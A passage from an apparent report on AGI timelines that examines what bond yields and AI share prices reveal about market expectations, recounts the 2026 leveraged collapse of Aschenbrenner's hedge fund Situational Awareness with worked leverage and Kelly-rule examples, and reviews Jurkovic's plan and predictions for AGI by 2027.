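| Chance of the AGI boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
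|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 25.1% |

A small chance of a boom hardly affects the ten-year interest rate. If the boom came, people would be more than eight times richer by 2036, and a fixed repayment would matter little to them. The repayment would matter far more if the boom never came, so lenders set the rate mainly for that case.

### Growth and interest rates in the past

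Earlier studies had found only a modest link between growth and real interest rates, and some had found a negative one. Chow and colleagues suspected a measurement problem. A real rate depends on the inflation that lenders expect, which economists often had to estimate from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which are already real rates because the bonds' payments rise with prices.

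In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on these bonds tended to precede faster economic growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Chow and colleagues found a similar link in 89 countries when they calculated real rates from professional forecasters' predictions of inflation.

This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The longest of the four bond series, Britain's, begins in 1985, so it doesn't cover even two separate 20-year periods. The data points also aren't independent, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Growth in these countries varied by only a few percentage points, and nobody has observed how lenders behave when they expect 30% growth.

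### What a real rate of 3% implies

The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year yield has risen a good deal since Chow et al. first made their argument.

| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| 31 March 2026 | 2.75% |
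| 20 August 2026 | 3.02% |
| 24 September 2026 | About 2.95% |

Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, says investors haven't seen a 3% yield in 25 years. In their original essay of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the much lower yields of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. The yield has since nearly doubled, as it should if investors now expect transformative AI sooner.

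It could also have doubled for other reasons. Halperin discussed several in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Central banks had raised rates to fight inflation, and AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Meta alone had sold about $27 billion of bonds in one issue. That borrowing is partly a bet on AGI, but it raises interest rates even if the lenders think the bet is foolish. The US government is also borrowing heavily, and its budget office projects that federal debt will grow from 100% of the economy's annual output to 172% by 2055.

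Expected inflation explains little of this year's rise in ten-year bond yields. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year bonds from late February to late September and found that most of the rise was in real rates. That leaves expectations of AGI, government debt and data-centre borrowing as possible causes, and we can't tell from yields alone how much each contributed.

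The level of the rate is just as hard to interpret. In the ten-year table, today's 2.9% corresponds to no chance of a boom. But if people didn't discount the future (β = 1), ordinary growth would imply a rate of only 2%, and a 10% chance of a boom would bring it to 2.9%. Nobody can measure patience precisely enough to tell which interpretation is right. With γ = 2, ordinary growth alone would imply 5.1%, which is more than today's rate, so the formula leaves something out.

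Large probabilities are easier to rule out, since a 50% chance of the boom would imply a rate of about 8% even with β = 1. Halperin similarly thinks interest rates show that markets aren't at all confident of 30% growth in the next 20 or 30 years, but couldn't show whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%.

These rates are informative about transformative AI, which changes the whole economy. They are much less informative about AGI, and offer almost no guidance on whether a laboratory will have it by 2028. A bond investor could agree with Kokotajlo that an Automated Coder will arrive in 2028 and still accept 3% if she also thought that hospitals, builders and governments would take decades to change how they work. Markets have not priced in an economic transformation within ten years as likely, though they may have priced in a small chance of one.

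### Saving to own a share of AI labour

Some economists think the formula understates how much the expectation of AGI should raise rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over all human work. The wages then go to whoever controls the AI, and households that are wealthier when it arrives control more of it. In the paper's main case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

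Each household therefore tries to accumulate capital before AI arrives. Bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labour, so the household will lend money only at an interest rate high enough to make up for the capital it could have owned instead. All the households in the model are alike and save equally, so none gets ahead, and they all consume less than they would have if they had agreed not to compete.

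Maresca assumed 30% growth after AI arrives and used two sets of arrival forecasts, one based on Cotra's and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Forecasts that households believe | One-year rate without the motive | One-year rate with it | 30-year rate without the motive | 30-year rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

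The Metaculus forecasts have such a large effect on one-year loans because they put more weight on the next few years. If wealth mattered even more and AI labour went disproportionately to the rich, with shares proportional to the fourth power of wealth, the one-year rate under these forecasts would rise only from 16.34% to 18.51%.

Actual rates are nowhere near these figures, and the model's assumptions explain much of the difference. In the model, every household believes the forecasts, whereas most real households have probably never looked at one. The model's households also save about 80% of the economy's output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme, suggesting that real behaviour would be more moderate. But his model does show that people can save more in anticipation of AGI, contrary to Chow and colleagues' account, while interest rates still rise.

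### Bond yields when new models come out

Bond investors' reactions to AI news can also show what they believe. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released one.

Some outsiders get access to a model before the public does, so the researchers began measuring yields before each release. They used one window of 15 trading days on either side of the release and another of 30. To see whether the changes could be due to chance, they picked 5,000 random sets of dates, with the same number in each year, and repeated the calculation for each.

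Yields fell around the releases. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

The researchers then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus users' median forecast of when the first general AI system will appear. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases and showed no significant change around the rest. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite, that good news about AI should raise yields because people will want to save less.

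Andrews and Farboodi tested how robust the result was. It didn't depend on any single release, though leaving out some combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant. It held, at least for longer-term bonds, when they allowed for economic news and stock-market volatility. The evidence was weaker in a test that allowed for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another. That test had to leave out releases after early July 2025. With good and bad news combined, its declines were significant at the 5% level only for ordinary bonds of 10 to 20 years in the shorter window, and the result as a whole was not significant at that level after the correction for the number of bonds tested.

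The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the overall rise in yields. Thirty declines of 0.1 percentage points would, if permanent, have lowered the 30-year real yield by three points, yet it rose by more than a point between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Either other factors raised yields by about four points, or the declines faded after the six weeks, or the estimates are too large.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

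Taken at face value, the declines mean investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. The researchers consider this surprisingly large.

Less fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. But that ratio changed for long-term bonds around the releases.

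AGI's effect on interest rates may depend on who gets the money. Maresca has since built a second model, and its result contradicts the prediction of his first. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi say the rate falls because AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold safe bonds may become poorer even as the economy booms, so they want to save more.

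Daniel Björkegren's findings in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) fit this explanation. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few shareholders and open ones to spread the gains more widely. Björkegren didn't directly test whether investors reason this way, and he had few open releases to study.

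AI could also make the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* reports a calculation by Kung, Paron and a co-author that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue grows with the economy while much government spending doesn't. If investors fully expected that growth, yields on ordinary bonds would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. But if investors do think AI makes the government safer to lend to, the price of insurance against a US default should fall when a promising model appears, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, which would leave less to repay the debt.

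Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues, against Chow and colleagues, that the effect on interest rates also depends on the form growth takes. If AGI only made existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar in 2036 would buy things people already had in abundance. If it produced a treatment that added 20 years of healthy life, people might save heavily now to afford it.

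Because there is no agreement on whether AGI should raise or lower interest rates, a 3% yield is weaker evidence against short timelines than it seemed in 2023. In Maresca's second model, bond investors could fully expect AGI and still lend at or below today's rates.

### Whether share prices are a better guide

Share prices are also ambiguous. AGI would increase companies' future profits, which should raise their value, but if it also raised interest rates, investors would discount those profits more heavily. For a share in the whole economy, the two effects cancel exactly when γ = 1, and when γ is higher, faster growth lowers the price. The risk of extinction also lowers the price. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of the chip designer Nvidia.

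Differences between companies' share prices should be more informative. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), if investors believe in AGI, prices should be high for companies that own it or supply what it needs, and low for companies it could replace. The market moved in this direction in 2026, when software shares fell and investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic. But the same pattern would appear if investors expected AI to be merely a very profitable product that took customers from older software.

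Anthropic's valuation is too low to suggest that investors are confident of more than that. At early December's price, the company is worth about $2.2 trillion, or about 2% of the world's annual output. Someone certain that Anthropic alone would have powerful AI by spring, and could keep the profits, would pay many times as much. An investor who expects powerful AI but thinks competition or taxes will take most of the gains could reasonably pay less.

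High prices for AI shares don't necessarily mean that investors think AGI is likely, either. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which Chen had AI agents write, treats AI shares as a kind of insurance. A lawyer who fears that AI will destroy her income can buy shares that would soar if it did. She may pay more than the shares' expected profits justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. In Maresca's second model, by contrast, shares have to offer returns over 20 percentage points higher than those of safe bonds to attract buyers. Nobody can convert the price of an AI share into a probability of AGI until economists can decide between such models.

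### Betting against the bond market

Investors who think the market is wrong about AGI can try to profit from the error, and some have. The best-known is the hedge fund Situational Awareness. If enough investors did this with enough money, prices would move until they reflected those investors' forecast. Chow and colleagues' interpretation of interest rates depends on such investors existing.

There may be too few investors betting on transformative AI, because the bet pays off only in a narrow range of futures. According to *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)*, an essay from the effective altruism community, an investor must foresee transformative AI before market prices reflect it, and prices must then adjust while money can still buy something she wants. She gains nothing if AI advances faster than prices can adjust, if it makes everyone so rich that money is irrelevant,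 or if it kills her. The essay's rough guess is a 25% chance that investing for transformative AI turns out to work, and the investor must still choose the right assets.

| Bet | Pays off if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sell borrowed long-term bonds | Real interest rates rise before AGI arrives | Good news about AI lowers yields instead |
| Take a long fixed-rate loan and spend or invest the money | AGI makes repayment easy or irrelevant | AGI doesn't come and the debt remains |
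| Buy shares in chip makers or AI companies | They keep the profits from AGI | The price already reflects the hope, or competition removes the profit |
| Buy options that pay only if share prices rise sharply | The boom comes before the options expire | It comes a month too late |
| Buy commodities | AGI makes everything else cheap to produce | AI also makes commodities cheaper to extract |

The most direct way to bet on Chow and colleagues' theory is to short bonds, which means borrowing a bond, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Suppose an inflation-linked bond makes a single payment in 30 years. If its yield rises from 3% to 6%, its price falls by 58%, and most of that is profit for the investor. If the yield falls to 2% instead, the price rises by 34%. An investor who had shorted three dollars' worth of these bonds for every dollar of her own money would then lose everything,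 even if AGI arrived the following year.

A bet against long-term bonds costs little to hold at the moment. According to EconoTimes, ten-year government bonds yield 5.07% and two-year ones 4.86%, so someone who sells the former and puts the money in the latter loses only about 0.2% a year, plus fees. The greater danger is that the bet loses money just when the forecast behind it looks right. Andrews and Farboodi found that government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around promising model releases, and a fall of that size raises the price of the 30-year bond by about 3%.

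Borrowing at a fixed rate avoids some of this danger, because a mortgage lender can't demand early repayment when bond prices move. It is also the only bet in the table that could benefit someone who expects extinction, since she can spend the money first. But a borrower who spends the money in 2026 because she expects AGI in 2028 may still be making payments in 2056. Few people would take that risk because of a forecast, which is another reason to doubt that interest rates fully reflect what people believe about AGI.

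## Situational Awareness: a hedge fund built on AGI by 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that market prices did not yet reflect the prospect of AGI, and he started a hedge fund to profit if he was right. A hedge fund invests for institutions and wealthy people and, unlike most funds, can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. He named the fund Situational Awareness, after an essay he had published in June 2024. The fund multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, then lost two thirds of the total in July.

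### The forecast in the essay

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was in his early twenties when he wrote the 165-page essay. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. Computing power for training was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective annually. Together they multiplied "effective compute" by about ten a year, or about 10,000 in four years. Developers were also "unhobbling" the models, for instance by turning chatbots into agents.

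He expected another jump of the same size by 2027 and called it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do an AI researcher's work. The argument depends on each tenfold increase in effective compute continuing to add about as much ability as the last.

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner predicted that companies would spend many trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade, and that American electricity production would have to grow by tens of percent. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had become an industrial process, in which the next model would need a giant new computer cluster and new power plants, and the industry would soon need new chip factories.

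*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of the essay, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That suited the fund, which could make money from the computing and energy forecasts even if AGI came late. It needed AI companies to keep buying chips and electricity, which they would do as long as they believed better models would be profitable.

### From forecast to shares

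The fund's first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that the fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025.

TBPN Digest (2025) describes the fund's early portfolio as chip companies, power producers and a private stake in Anthropic. By March 2026 its largest reported holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity. Fortune (2026) also listed the computing supplier CoreWeave and the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, adds the memory chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and Sandisk.

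| Forecast | Investment | Why it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity will be scarce | Bloom Energy; the power company Vistra | Data centres will pay more for power they can get quickly |
| AI companies will need far more data centres | CoreWeave and its rival Nebius | They can rent out computing while others are still building |
| Sites with a power supply will be scarce | Bitcoin miners such as Cipher Mining | Miners already have large grid connections and can house AI chips instead |
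| Larger models will need more memory | SK Hynix, Kioxia, Sandisk, Micron | Few companies make these chips, so prices rise when demand does |
| The best models will be very valuable | Anthropic | The developer keeps part of the value |
| AI will replace much existing software | Short positions in Salesforce and Intuit | Their shares will fall as customers turn to AI |

The fund took short positions, which are bets that shares will fall, to profit if AI destroyed older businesses and to offset losses on its other shares if the whole market fell.

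Many investors tried to follow Aschenbrenner through the quarterly holdings reports, called 13Fs, that large funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports are easy to misread. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) gives a total of $13.68 billion for the end of March, more than twice the figure three months earlier. But $8.46 billion of that was put options on the shares of chip companies. A put option gains value when a share falls, and a 13F shows the value of the shares the option covers, which can be many times what the fund paid for it. More than 60% of the reported portfolio was therefore a bet against chip companies, or insurance against a fall in their shares.

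The puts included bets against Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and Taiwan's TSMC. Bankless reports that the fund also held call options, which gain value when a share rises, on Micron and TSMC. Aschenbrenner may have been insuring his favourite holdings against a general fall in chip shares, or he may have expected Nvidia in particular to lose its dominance, as he has since told investors. A 13F can't show which, because it omits short sales, foreign shares such as SK Hynix, private stakes and the fund's debts.

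### What happened to $100

The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025. In 2026 its returns were far more extreme. The table shows how the value of $100 held in the fund at the start of that year changed.

| End of | Reported return | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Up 270% since January | $370 |
| June 2026 | Up 439% since January | $539 |
| July 2026 | Down 67% in the month | About $178 |
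| September 2026 | Down 65% in the quarter | About $189 |

The June figure comes from Kim (2026), a technology journalist, and the July figure from Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters, who saw Aschenbrenner's letter to investors. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the return for the year to September as 88.5% after fees, which matches the last row. The fund had regained about 6% in August and September. It would have to gain another 186% to get back to $539.

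In November the German magazine Börse Online said the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 (Klotter, *Nicht schon wieder*, 2026). The figure apparently comes from the fall in the holdings reported in the fund's 13F filings, which were down to $1.58 billion by the end of September. But the fund had sold most of those shares and used the money to repay its lenders. The sale made the 13F total much smaller without itself causing investors a loss close to 92%.

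The fund's own percentages can mislead in the opposite direction, because most of the money arrived late. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, writes that the fund grew within months from $3 billion to as much as $45 billion, including up to $20 billion of new money. If the highest figures are right, investors had about $23 billion at stake, made up of the starting $3 billion and the new money. A 67% loss on $45 billion is about $30 billion, the figure the fund gave investors for July, and would have left $15 billion. Other reports put the remainder nearer $10 billion. As a group, investors may therefore have lost at least $8 billion over a period in which the fund could accurately report an 80% gain. An investor who joined at the end of June had lost 65% by the end of September.

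Jane Street, a large trading firm, had money in the fund. According to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026), the firm lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that investment and partly on its own bets on Asian shares. It was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. Jane Street said its stake in the fund was now flat for the year. The fund itself was up 80%, so the firm had probably added money after the price had risen.

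### The collapse in July

The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund was leveraged three to four times. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own. Leverage of three usually means that a fund holds three dollars of assets for each dollar of its own, having borrowed the other two. On either reading, the fund had borrowed at least twice its own capital.

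Its lenders were prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that lend to hedge funds and hold the funds' shares as collateral. As Sosnick explains, this encourages funds to borrow more when prices rise, because more valuable collateral supports a larger loan. If the collateral's value falls too far, the broker makes a margin call, and the fund must add collateral or sell shares to repay part of the loan.

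In the second half of July, traders began to worry that spending on AI infrastructure was not producing clear returns. The semiconductor industry had its worst month since 2002, and memory shares fell by about 30%. The software companies that Aschenbrenner had bet against rose by about as much, The Free Press (2026) reports, so the fund was losing on its long and short positions at the same time.

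According to the Journal, rivals then worked out what the fund owned and shorted those holdings, expecting that it would have to sell. Working this out was easier than usual because so many people had studied the fund's filings. Some of those who had copied its holdings probably sold too. On Friday 24 July Aschenbrenner told his investors that the fund was in trouble, and Kim writes that several of its top positions fell by 30% or more over the next three trading days. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further.

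An example shows how the process reinforces itself. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares, and its broker requires the fund's own money to be at least 25% of the shares' value. Prices then drop 20%.

| Step | Shares | Debt | Fund's own money | Own money as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $300 | $200 | $100 | 33% |
| Prices drop by 20% | $240 | $200 | $40 | 17% |
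| Fund sells $80 of shares to repay debt | $160 | $120 | $40 | 25% |
| Its selling lowers prices by another 5% | $152 | $120 | $32 | 21% |
| Fund sells a further $24 | $128 | $96 | $32 | 25% |

The fund has now sold more than a third of its shares at low prices, and its latest sale may set off another margin call. If prices returned to their starting level the next morning, the fund would have only $72 of its original $100. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost nothing.

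By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was trying to sell whatever he could. Bloomberg reported that he offered the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks stakes in private companies, including $3.5 billion of his Anthropic holding, but no deal followed. He negotiated past midnight with two much larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of the publicly traded shares that Situational Awareness held, at more than 10% below their market price. Situational Awareness used the cash to pay off its lenders.

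Prices rebounded once traders knew the forced selling was over, so part of July's fall reflected the fund's distress rather than news about AI. The fund missed the recovery because it had already sold. Sosnick thinks Citadel probably made a double-digit percentage gain in less than a day.

The fund kept its stake in Anthropic, worth roughly $5 billion according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. The stake had no daily share price for rivals to push down, and it was the fund's most successful surviving investment. 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) reports that its value has risen about 14.8-fold since the fund bought it in early 2025. If Sequoia or Greenoaks had agreed to the sale, the fund would have sold much of the stake less than four months before Anthropic's shares went public.

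### Why a correct forecast does not protect a borrower

A fund that owns L dollars of assets for every dollar of its own has borrowed L − 1 dollars. If its assets fall by a fraction x, they are worth L(1 − x), but the debt stays the same. The fund's own money is then

L(1 − x) − (L − 1) = 1 − Lx

This reaches zero when x = 1/L. With leverage of three, a 33% fall wipes out the fund, and with leverage of four, a 25% fall does. By this calculation, July's 30% drop in memory shares would have cost Aschenbrenner's fund at least 90% of its money. It lost 67%, presumably because its stake in Anthropic didn't fall, some other holdings fell less than memory shares, and it sold some shares as prices dropped.

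The formula does not include the assets' future value. Suppose an investor correctly predicts that a share will double by the end of 2027, but its price first drops 30% in a single move. Her broker applies the same 25% rule and charges no interest.

| Assets per dollar of her own | Left of her $100 after the fall | Value once the share has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $70 | $200 |
| $2 | $40 | $300 |
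| $3 | $10 | $84 |
| $4 | $0 | $0 |

With leverage of three, she still has $10 after the fall, but the broker makes her sell most of her shares at the bottom, so she ends with a loss even though the share doubled. With leverage of four, she loses everything before the price recovers. A better forecast of AGI wouldn't have helped her, because she would have needed to forecast the share price at every moment before 2027, which is much harder.

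Short positions can reduce or increase the loss. If a fund is also short S dollars of other shares and their price rises by a fraction y, its own money becomes 1 − Lx − Sy. A fund with leverage of two that is also short one dollar of software shares would keep 70% of its money if AI and software shares both fell by 30%. It would keep only 10% if AI shares fell by 30% and software shares rose by 30%, as roughly happened in July.

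### The Kelly rule

The mathematician John Kelly published a rule in 1956 for deciding how much to risk on a favourable bet. For a bet that pays b dollars per dollar staked and wins with probability p, the fraction of her money that a gambler should stake is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Over many bets, this fraction makes her money grow faster than any other. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%.

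| Fraction staked each time | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 40% | −0.2% |
| 60% | −8.1% |
| 100% | Total loss the first time she loses |

A gambler who stakes 40% has the same excellent odds as one who stakes 20%, and her average winnings are higher. But a few lucky people account for that average, and the typical player slowly goes broke because a gain of the same percentage doesn't make up for a loss. Someone who loses 40% has to gain 67% to recover.

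The equivalent for an investor in shares is a simple approximation:

best leverage = (expected return − cost of borrowing) ÷ volatility²

Volatility measures how widely returns vary from year to year. If an investor expects AI shares to return 30% a year more than her borrowing costs, and their volatility is 50%, the best leverage for long-run growth is the expected excess return divided by the square of the volatility, or 0.30 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 times. At 3.5 times, about the middle of the range reported for Aschenbrenner's fund, her money would typically shrink by 38% a year, even if her forecast of the average return were right. For 3.5 times to be the best leverage, she would have to expect the shares to beat her borrowing costs by 88% a year.

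Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 might believe that. Under the rule, she then borrows most when she is most confident, so an error in her forecast also makes her bet the wrong size. The formula also assumes that she can adjust her holdings gradually without moving prices, and Aschenbrenner's fund was much too large to do that.

Many investors therefore stake about half of what the rule recommends. This gives up a quarter of the growth but cuts the chance of ever falling to a third of the original money from one in three to about 4%. When The Free Press asked the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness about the collapse, he replied, "You never go full Kelly." The magazine takes "full Kelly" to mean pursuing the highest possible return with no regard for loss. The Kelly rule is more cautious than that, because an investor who follows it never risks everything on a bet that might fail.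 Unless Aschenbrenner expected enormous returns, he had borrowed well beyond what the rule recommends.

### Aschenbrenner's account and his critics'

Aschenbrenner wrote to investors on 30 July, "We let you down this month." He took full responsibility and admitted that the fund had come closer to a permanent loss of capital "than is acceptable to us". He compared the events to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". He wrote that the fund had tried to stay within its risk limits, but that prices moved against it quickly and buyers disappeared.

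The comparison is partly fair. A sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail, and traders attacked the fund because they expected it to sell. But a bank can't operate without deposits, whereas the fund could have held the same shares without loans. Rivals could still have shorted its holdings, but they couldn't have forced it to sell.

The Free Press calls the fund's portfolio "the opposite of a hedge", because buying AI infrastructure and shorting software were both bets that AI would advance quickly and that investors would recognise it. The short positions might have protected the fund if all technology shares fell together, but not if investors came to doubt AI in particular, since software shares could then rise, causing losses on the shorts too. Jefferies had earlier declined to act as the fund's prime broker because of concerns about its hedging, according to Hedgeweek's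 *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which cites the Financial Times.

The put options from the first quarter complicate this criticism. They covered $8.46 billion of chip shares and would have gained value in July if the fund still held them. But options expire, and the fund had grown enormously since March. Any that remained were far too small to prevent a 67% loss.

Kim compares the fund with Long-Term Capital Management and Archegos, which began with good ideas and collapsed after borrowing too much. Elon Musk made a similar point in November, 凤凰网 reports. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence and robots would far surpass people, but said timing matters a great deal when an exponential trend is so volatile.

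The SEC has sent subpoenas to large Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading, as Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. Such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is a target, and it can end without action. The fund replied that regulators could be expected to examine a fund with such high returns and dramatic losses, and promised to cooperate.

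### Plans since July

Within a week of the sale to Citadel, Aschenbrenner's fund had made a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund built up a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before those shares fell again in October. The 88.5% gain for the year is measured only through September, so it excludes any losses from that fall or gains from Anthropic's share sale in November.

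On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages. The fund has stopped borrowing and short selling, is hiring a chief risk officer and isn't taking new money, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). His new principle is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He expects to short shares again one day and may borrow again, but less than before.

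Aschenbrenner may return to borrowing fairly soon. Five days before the letter, the Financial Times reported that he had discussed new loans with banks, including Jefferies, and was considering raising money in 2027, though neither plan was final. Leverage of 1.5 would be much safer than what he had, since it would take a 67% fall to wipe out the fund, but a repeat of July's 30% drop in memory shares would still cost it 45%. Even without loans, the fund is poorly diversified. Its Anthropic stake may be about half of the assets it manages, and Aschenbrenner has said he might reduce it.

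The loss has not made his forecasts more cautious. According to 凤凰网, the November letter contains several that outsiders can check.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude does half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | Claude does 95% of it |
| End of 2027 | AI researchers surpass human ones; OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue above $1 trillion |
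| 2028 | Full superintelligence |

Aschenbrenner concedes that the curve behind the first two dates is a hypothesis that he didn't fit to data. The revenue forecast is easier to judge. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October and OpenAI's was about $50 billion in November, so their total would have to grow more than sevenfold in 13 months to meet it. He suggests that 50,000 companies might each pay about $20 million a year for Claude. Professional investors mostly expect Anthropic to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by then.

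Aschenbrenner's original forecast that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 has up to 13 months left. Anthropic's staff use AI to do research much faster, but the company doesn't think its latest model is close to replacing them. There is less sign of the economic change he expects. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, cites The New Yorker's observation that the American economy is on course to grow by about 3% this year, while Aschenbrenner has predicted more than 10%. Unemployment was 4.1% in October. Workers who use AI said in August that it saved them about 2% of their time.

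## Planning for one date or for a range of dates

Aschenbrenner tied his fund to a forecast and borrowed so much that one bad month nearly ended it. People with less money at stake make similar choices when they change careers, hire staff or sign a lease. They can pick a date for AGI and plan backwards from it, or look for plans that work well enough whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2050. Nikola Jurkovic has published a detailed plan built on a single date, but the philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody knows enough to plan that way.

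### Jurkovic's plan for AGI by the end of 2027

Jurkovic published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, when his median date for AGI was the end of 2027. He had led several small workshops on short timelines, and he set out what he and about 50 participants thought a person should do if that date was right, but he didn't argue for the date itself.

Jurkovic was writing mainly for people who work on AI safety, but much of his advice applies to any career. His main advice is to skip preparatory steps. For example, a graduate who plans to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning company so that an AGI company will hire her later should consider applying to the AGI company now. He also told readers to focus on work that has to be finished before AGI arrives, because "AGI can do the rest", and suggested that they write down what they intended to do by the end of 2025, 2026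 and 2027.

He advised readers to "invest accordingly", since some assets would gain much more than others if AGI came within three years. He expected savings to be useful for sudden opportunities as AI took off, but he wasn't sure what money would be good for after superintelligence. He warned against debt because he thought the most important research jobs would soon require a security clearance, which debt can make harder to get. He also told readers to look after their health. Someone who expects the next three years to be decisive may be tempted to work much longer hours, and could be worn out before the most important work begins.

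If AGI arrives later than expected, following some of these recommendations would do much more harm than following others. Applying early for a job takes an afternoon and might end in rejection, and sleeping properly is a good idea whenever AGI arrives. Giving up a doctorate because AGI could do the research later might damage a whole career. Jurkovic acknowledged that some projects are worthwhile only if AGI takes a long time, but thought people should value them less than they would if AGI were 20 years away.

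### His predictions for 2025 and 2026

Jurkovic also described how the three years might go, so readers can check the story behind the plan.

| Due | Prediction | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI scores about 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench | Too high: the best score was 74.5% |
| End of 2025 | AI competently does most two-hour programming tasks from real work | About right |
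| End of 2026 | AI competently does coding tasks that take people several days | Met for work that is easy to check |
| End of 2026 | Employees of AGI companies are "thoroughly freaked out" | Largely met |
| Late 2026 | The US government locks down the AGI companies | Unmet, with 26 days left |
| End of 2027 | AGI | Not yet due |

The two-hour prediction was close. The best model at the end of 2025 had a METR time horizon of about five hours, which corresponds to roughly two hours on AI companies' own tasks. The prediction for 2026 holds for the huge, easily checked software projects that Redwood Research described, but not for less tidy work.

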